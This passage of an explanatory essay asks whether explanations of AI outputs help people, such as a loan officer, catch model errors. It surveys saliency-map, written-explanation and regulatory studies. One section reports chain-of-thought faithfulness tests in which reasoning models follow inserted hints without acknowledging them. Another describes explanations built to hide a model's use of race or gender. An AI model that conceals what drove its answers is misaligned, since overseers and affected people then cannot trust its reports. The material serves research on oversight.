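*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect what people do. Of the 47 that compared people who saw maps with people who didn't, about 55% reported a benefit, 30% harm and 70% no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find different effects under different conditions. They are a rough guide at best, since they don't account for the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

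The results differ by task. In studies where people judged the AI, for instance by predicting its output or looking for bias, maps were generally more helpful when the AI was wrong. In studies where people classified the image themselves with the AI's advice, maps helped only when the AI was right. The second task is closer to the loan officer's, since she has to decide about the applicant and not just about the model. An explanation that helps only when the advice is right is of little use to someone whose job is to catch errors.

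Müller describes several ways maps misled people. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped medical experts judge whether a disease was present, but only when the AI was right. They also led some experts to see disease in normal images. In a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps had no overall effect on how well people classified images, but they lowered accuracy on hard-to-distinguish images that had been altered to fool the AI. Müller suggests that people who didn't recognise what an image showed agreed with the AI because of the maps. In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, people with maps agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence outputs and less often with its high-confidence ones.

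Saliency maps weren't more useful on harder tasks either. They didn't help people estimate someone's age from a photograph, probably because people already knew where to look but couldn't judge an age from the wrinkles they saw. Nor did they make experts more accurate at finding mines in sonar images. In some studies, maps also slowed people down.

### Experiments with faulty advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, because people can improve just by deferring to a much better one. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI's advice made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further.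 The explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The invented example has the same pattern, but in this study the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, they saw the output of a normal AI model, and for others, the output of a model that was biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

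Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed this, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the normal model raised it. Explanations reduced this loss by about two points, but the confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may not have helped. The biased model's maps marked regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, which clinicians could in principle have noticed, but two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way. As in the experiments with hospital tags and dog breeds, people had trouble using an explanation to find a fault they didn't suspect.

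Explanations can also lower trust without helping people catch errors. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge decided, with an AI's help, which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw explanations reported less trust in the AI afterwards but did not perform better. Their comments suggested that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's boundary between malicious and harmless domains may have made cases seem more ambiguous.

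Lower trust would help only if people became more sceptical of wrong outputs in particular. An officer who became equally suspicious of every refusal would catch more wrong refusals but also overturn more correct ones.

### Why people accept a wrong output with an explanation

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Colleagues who explain their advice have usually thought about it, and a chart with coloured bars suggests that someone has analysed the case. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, supports this idea. In its online pricing experiment, explanations increased trust in the AI's competence, and that trust was associated with accepting more of its wrong advice. Müller similarly reports that people tend to infer that an AI is right when its saliency map highlights informative parts of an image. Even a perfectly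 faithful map doesn't justify that inference, because a network can use the right part of a photograph and still give the wrong answer. Experts with their own criteria may react differently, as the participants did in the cybersecurity experiment.

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested whether giving any reason, even an empty one, makes people more likely to agree to a request. They asked people at a photocopier to let someone go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when told the person was in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, while 42% agreed with the real one. People seem to have considered the reason only when agreeing would be a larger inconvenience.

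Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a program that recommended meals, with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and it measured the trust people reported, not whether they accepted bad recommendations. Still, it shows why a bank shouldn't treat officers' trust in an explained model as evidence that the explanations are informative.

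People also accept wrong outputs because checking takes effort. Suppose an officer believes that the model is wrong about one applicant in 20, and that missing an error will add 40 minutes to her work later. Checking a case then saves her two minutes on average (40/20), so it is worthwhile for her only if it takes less time than that. If the explanation takes five minutes to study, she will reasonably ignore it. If its professional look convinces her that the model is wrong only once in 100 cases, even a one-minute check will seem a waste of time.

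These figures are invented and leave out the harm to the applicant, which is usually much greater than the officer's extra work. A bank that wants her to check more would have to make errors matter more to her or make checking easier.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this account of people's choices in five experiments with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route.

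The explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, because checking a marked route takes far less effort than solving a large maze. They did not reduce it in easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as easily on their own. The benefit depended on how easy the explanation was to use. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for right answers.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that leads to the exit proves the suggestion is right. Few explanations prove whether the answer is right. Müller cites a 2023 review in which Fok and Weld concluded that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's output. A saliency map shows which part of an X-ray the network used, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour.

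This also explains some of the exceptions in Müller's review. Saliency maps did not generally help people classify images, but one type helped experienced chess players choose moves. Finding the pieces that matter can be most of the difficulty in choosing a move, and an experienced player can then work out the consequences herself. Two other types of map made the players worse, so a suitable task doesn't guarantee that a map will help. People tended to miss important features that a map didn't highlight.

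How much the explanation helps the loan officer depends on what kind of error the model has made. Suppose the model refuses a freelance translator, and the explanation is "no steady income". The officer opens the translator's bank statements and finds that he has received about the same amount every month for three years. With the explanation, she knew which of the many entries to check, and she found in two minutes that the model's input was wrong.

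But suppose his income really is irregular. The explanation is faithful and the input is correct, but the refusal may still be wrong, because he has savings that aren't among the model's inputs or because people like him usually repay. The explanation can't make this easy to check, so the officer has to use her own knowledge of lending or ask for more evidence. A bank that tested its explanations only on data-entry mistakes would greatly overestimate how well they protect applicants.

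### Deciding before seeing the advice

A bank can also change the point at which officers see the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. In one design, people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they had to ask for it.

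Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing the advice and an explanation, but they did not eliminate it. People tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a bank that chose a screen based on its officers' preferences might well pick one that makes them miss more errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

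When people record a judgment before seeing the model's advice, researchers can also see what the advice changed. Suppose an officer approves an applicant, then changes her mind because the model wrongly recommends refusing him. The advice caused her mistake. If she had already decided to refuse him, she would probably have made the same mistake alone, although the model's agreement may have made her more confident. An experiment that records only final decisions counts both cases as overreliance.

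Committing first takes longer, however, and an officer who has already written down a decision may defend it against a model that is right. Committing first also gives her little protection against wrong outputs if she has no better basis for judging the case than the model does.

### Learning when to trust the model

Officers might learn from experience which of the model's outputs to trust, but most experiments give people little chance to do so. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had drawn on. In a typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without finding out which were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

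Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this feedback, again measuring performance against the better of the human and the AI:

| Condition | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that people can use explanations to recognise the AI's mistakes only after they have seen which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers. They could do this without understanding the model.

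The evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback, and the interval around their average ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the tasks may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added other features of the studies to their analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they say only an experiment could establish the cause.

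Some studies have used saliency maps to teach people a task instead of advising them on each case. Müller found that people who saw the maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories were consistently more accurate in a later test. But the benefit depends on the quality of the explanations. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues gave 160 people an AI's advice. People learned faulty reasoning from incorrect explanations, even when the advice was right, and did worse at the task afterwards without the AI.

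The loan officer would also have trouble getting the feedback. It may take years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. She will never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so she can learn almost nothing about the model's wrong refusals unless the bank lends to some of the applicants that the model would turn down.

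## Written explanations from language models

A bank may also use a language model, a program trained to continue text, to read the application and advise the officer in words. A written explanation is easier to follow than a row of coloured bars. But unlike a heat map, which only marks parts of the input the model received, it can give any reason, even an irregular repayment history that appears nowhere in the application.

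### Reasons before the answer and after it

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it. If the model answers first and gives its reasons afterwards, the written reasons can't have affected the answer. They may fit the answer well but have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. But the answer may not depend on it, or something in the application may bias both the reasoning and the answer without appearing in either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model, found that the final answer did not always result from the reasoning. Many users don't see this text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead, according to *Evaluating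 the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's written explanations of its output don't explain the model. When someone asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text, without access to the internal values that produced its first output. Asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't solve the problem. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe, and contrasts them with LIME and SHAP, which analysts compute from the model itself. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and listed in legal databases.

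A model's written explanation might name the real influences on its answer, even though nothing guarantees that it will. Similarly, a colleague who has worked beside a loan officer for years can often explain her decisions correctly without access to her thoughts. Researchers can test whether a model's explanations name the real influences.

### Adding a hint

Researchers can test an explanation by adding something to the prompt that may change the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the bank's language model recommends approving an applicant. A researcher adds the line "The branch manager thinks we should refuse" and runs the model again. If the model now recommends refusal and gives only the applicant's rent as the reason, its explanation has left out the line that changed the answer.

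According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Ordinary language models may mention hints even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they rarely mentioned such cues, while reasoning models did so more often, with large differences between cues.

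Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference to it.

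The figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
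| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Reasoning can mention the professor but present the answer as independently reasoned, which a keyword search would count as an acknowledgement and a stricter judge would not. Because the rates depend on how acknowledgement is measured, the 2026 figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed.

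An officer who reads only a model's final answer may learn much less than one who reads its full reasoning. In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A failed hint test is strong evidence against an explanation, provided that the hint, not chance, changed the answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the text may mention the manager's opinion but leave out the effect of the applicant's name, which nobody thought to test.

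### Altering the reasoning

In the other test, a researcher changes the displayed reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. Suppose the model writes that an applicant has £1,100 a month left after rent, that the repayments are £300, and that the bank should approve the loan. The researcher changes £1,100 to £100 and lets the model continue. If it now recommends refusal, the answer depended on that step.

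Young describes how Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether earlier Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning, by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. How much the answers depended on it varied from task to task. More recent tests use similar changes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes all the later ones, so that the model can't copy its old conclusion. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) has a language model write a plausible but wrong next step.

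*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that deleting steps tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. If the model still approves the loan after the change to £100, it may have ignored the sum, which would make the reasoning decorative, or it may have corrected the mistake, which would not.

If corrupting a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the model may still have relied on something other than the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) studied texts that end with a line such as "The answer is 12". When the researchers removed that line and kept all the reasoning, the effect of corrupting the end of the text fell nearly twentyfold in a small model. The model had mostly relied on the stated answer. The finding covers only small to moderate-sized models and texts with such a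 closing line, but earlier tests often used that format.

An explanation can pass the alteration test and still be incomplete. The branch manager's opinion might lead the model to exaggerate the applicant's rent in its reasoning, and the exaggerated rent might lead it to refuse him. The explanation would pass because the answer depends on the reasoning, but it would leave out the manager's opinion.

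### Predicting the model from its own account

An incomplete explanation might still help people predict the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* using counterfactual simulation. For example, judges might see a model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer about a sports car. The judges made their predictions first without the model's explanation, then with it.

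With language models as judges, explanations raised the prediction accuracy of a weaker judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. In a smaller test on 50 questions with seven alterations each, people also predicted better with explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise reports that a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior.

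These are some of the best results for written explanations, but they have limitations. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. The people had already tried each question once before seeing the explanation. The gains also varied with how the researchers altered the questions.

Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than a justification written afterwards. For the weaker judge, the average gain was 30.2 points with reasoning and 31.5 with a justification. For the stronger judge, it was 14.9 and 15.6. This is probably because both texts show what the model treats as true, such as a cheetah's top speed, which is enough to predict its answer about a sports car. A loan officer could likewise learn that the model treats freelance income as unsteady. She would be less likely to learn that its answers follow the branch manager's opinion,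 because the explanation may not mention him.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether written explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 school leavers, in five groups of 25, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, in percentage points.

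| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning distinguished right from wrong answers just as well as those who saw a two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. These figures don't support the sharp contrast that Palod and colleagues draw. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers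 from wrong ones.

The two-sided explanation still has an advantage where wrong answers have serious consequences, because people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so chance alone could easily produce the seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation, and the idea needs a larger trial. Two-sided explanations also fit Sarkar's proposal that a system asked to explain itself should state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The officer can check these arguments, though they don't describe how the model works.

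The ratings are more worrying than the judgments, because people felt they understood the AI best after reading text from a model that had played no part in its answers. After each problem, they rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had given the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards.

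### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a moral scenario, a model's verdict and its reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact, removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone with words like "might" or "definitely". People then reported whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

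| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Across all the texts, people reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no significant effect on their trust or their agreement with the verdict. Confident wording therefore seems to make people check less closely without making them feel more trusting, so a bank wouldn't discover the problem by surveying its officers about their trust.

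Some people may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention, and people may scrutinize moral questions less than loans. But missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six current models. A loan officer is even less likely to notice a missing hint than a missing step. If the explanation leaves out the branch manager's opinion, the remaining argument about rent can be complete and valid, so even careful reading won't reveal the omission.

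### Screening proposals

A field experiment suggests that written reasons can change decisions without improving them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with written reasons.

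Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than evaluators who worked alone, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. The written reasons increased compliance further but did not improve decisions further. Lane and colleagues also report signs that the reasons may lead evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. A bank should share this worry, since its officers are there to notice good applicants who don't fit the usual pattern.

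### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations directly with heat maps. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. The table shows how much the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

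| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. They also gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right, with an improvement of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the effects stayed the same, this advantage would disappear with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. Most of the improvement from AI help came from recognising harmless moles, so the averages don't show how many more cancers people would catch.

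In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the disease in photographs of many skin conditions. Without AI they were right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy.

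Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to medical knowledge. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which supports that explanation. But the physicians were right in one case in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose, and their result is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. The AI also influenced them. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis than if it came afterwards.

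Written explanations did help the physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

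Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed the advice about equally often when both the diagnosis and any explanation were wrong, 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. These figures don't support their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Asking for reasoning also made the model slightly more accurate (80% rather than 75%). The reasoning had no significant benefit in cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from better advice and a greater willingness to follow it.

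A list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications did worse. When the first diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists still followed it 80% of the time. So showing alternatives doesn't by itself make people critical. A bank that tries two-sided explanations should check whether its officers weigh both sides or just take the first.

### Whether fluent text widens the gap

The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is probably larger for text than for heat maps, because a written explanation states why a feature matters, while readers of a heat map have to work that out themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that stating the reason makes the AI's reasoning feel intuitive, and that naming a feature such as an irregular border can lead people to see one in an ambiguous image.

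The experiment with lay people is the best evidence so far. Compared with the prediction alone, the heat map added 0.9 points when the AI was right and took away 0.7 when it was wrong, while the text added 4.8 and took away 6.5. The text was more persuasive even though it had a weaker connection to the model. The heat map came from the network that had classified the photograph, but a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the text to fit that network's prediction.

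This doesn't establish that fluency was the cause. The text also contained more information than the heat map, including medical criteria that lay people may not have known, and the researchers' instructions may have made its tone more confident. The researchers also didn't measure how faithful either explanation was. When a model explains its own answers, the text might even be more faithful than a heat map, because it can state that a hint changed the answer.

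To settle the question, researchers would have to measure belief and faithfulness for the same outputs of the same model. They could train an image model that relies on a hospital tag, as in the earlier tests of saliency maps, and have it produce both a heat map and a written explanation. They would check how often each revealed the tag, then ask people whether they believed each explanation and what they thought the model would do without the tag. If people believed the text more often than the heat map but predicted the model's behavior no better with it, the gap would be larger for text.

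To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would also need to vary an explanation's wording while keeping its content the same. For example, they could describe a heat map in both polished and clumsy prose. If people believed the polished version more but predicted the model no better with it, fluency would explain the added belief. Better predictions would mean that the polish had also helped them understand the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* makes a related comparison between feature attributions expressed in words and explanations that models write themselves.

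## Explanations from a party with an interest in the decision

People can believe an explanation that isn't faithful to the model, and this matters most when the person giving it benefits from being believed. A developer looking for faults in the lending model has no such interest. If an explanation misleads her, the fault stays in the model, so she will try other methods and keep whichever ones help her find it. But a bank that refuses an applicant gains if he accepts the refusal, since he may challenge it if the explanation points to discrimination or a mistake. The bank also chooses the explanation method, the baseline and the features he sees.

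In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues call the developer's situation cooperative and the bank's adversarial. A company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it is also in a cooperative setting, because everyone wants the tool to work. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to explain themselves honestly, since a false explanation will make others trust them less later. But a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once and usually can't test what it tells him.

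The loan officer who gives the applicant the explanation didn't choose it either. It comes from the bank's modelling team or the company that sold the bank the model, and they probably want her to trust it.

### Choosing among true explanations

The bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying. The postcode of the applicant who scored 0.3 accounts for none of his shortfall with one baseline and all of it with another. Both attributions are correct, but a bank that expected trouble over its use of postcodes would prefer the first.

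Real models give the bank far more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of opaque model on German credit records with 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also built a small example with two groups of people and explained one decision twice, first comparing the person with their own group and then with everyone. Almost all the credit for the decision moved from one feature to the other.

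Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that no fact determines which post-hoc explanation of a decision is correct. Tests can exclude a method that ignores the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable methods is right, just as there is no single correct way to sort a shop's customers into groups. A loan applicant needs a true explanation to contest the decision or do better next time, but the bank can defend whichever explanation suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't serve their legal purpose in adversarial settings.

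The argument is convincing for a vague question such as "Why did the model refuse him?" but weaker for a precise one, such as whether the model would have approved him with a prosperous postcode, because that has only one answer. The bank's advantage comes largely from choosing which question to answer, so it would lose much of that advantage if the applicant or a court could choose instead.

Explanation methods can also be manipulated, which is worse than selective explanation. Bordt and colleagues note that researchers have done this, and that a model can rely on a hidden attribute while standard explanations of it look harmless.

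### What misleading explanations do to readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations change people's minds in *How do I fool you?* They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a readable model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most often wanted.

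In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 88% |

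The last explanation gave the same prediction as the model for 98.2% of the test cases, so a high rate of agreement didn't keep the students from being misled. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead people, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations do.

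In a July 2026 experiment, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani found that accurate information can also increase support for a discriminatory model. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive but is less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

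The researchers analysed answers from 83 people recruited online. Each person saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a few words about where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's features and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

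| Shown to participants | People | Trust in the model | Fairness towards races (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, prediction and origin | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy statistics added | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Charts and similar candidates added | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and they trusted it significantly more than the people who saw the least did. The evidence on fairness is weaker, because ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody in any group described the rule correctly.

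The participants were not loan officers, and with only eight candidates, they had little chance of discovering the rule. The extra information was also misleading, since charts of every feature imply that the model uses them all. This matters for regulation because a bank could meet a duty to tell the truth and still make its model look fairer by adding irrelevant facts. The law therefore also has to specify what an explanation must be about.

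### What European law requires

The Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract had already received an explanation, which the Court of Justice describes in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the assessment behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was incorrect.

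An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU set a more general standard, under which she has a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the result she received, the company must explain the difference. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

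The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. They exclude a plausible story about creditworthiness in general, and they should exclude charts of features that the model ignores. But they don't specify which of many true counterfactuals a bank should give.

This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty just by having an officer approve whatever a credit agency's score suggests. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

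The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision have the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system and applies even when a human takes part in the decision.

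Both articles were due to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reports that the main duties for credit assessment and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have kept its original date. However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a bank might argue that Article 86 can't apply before those rules do. If Article 86 already applies, applicants can demand explanations more than a year before banks have to ensure that their officers can oversee the model.

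### The charge of insincerity

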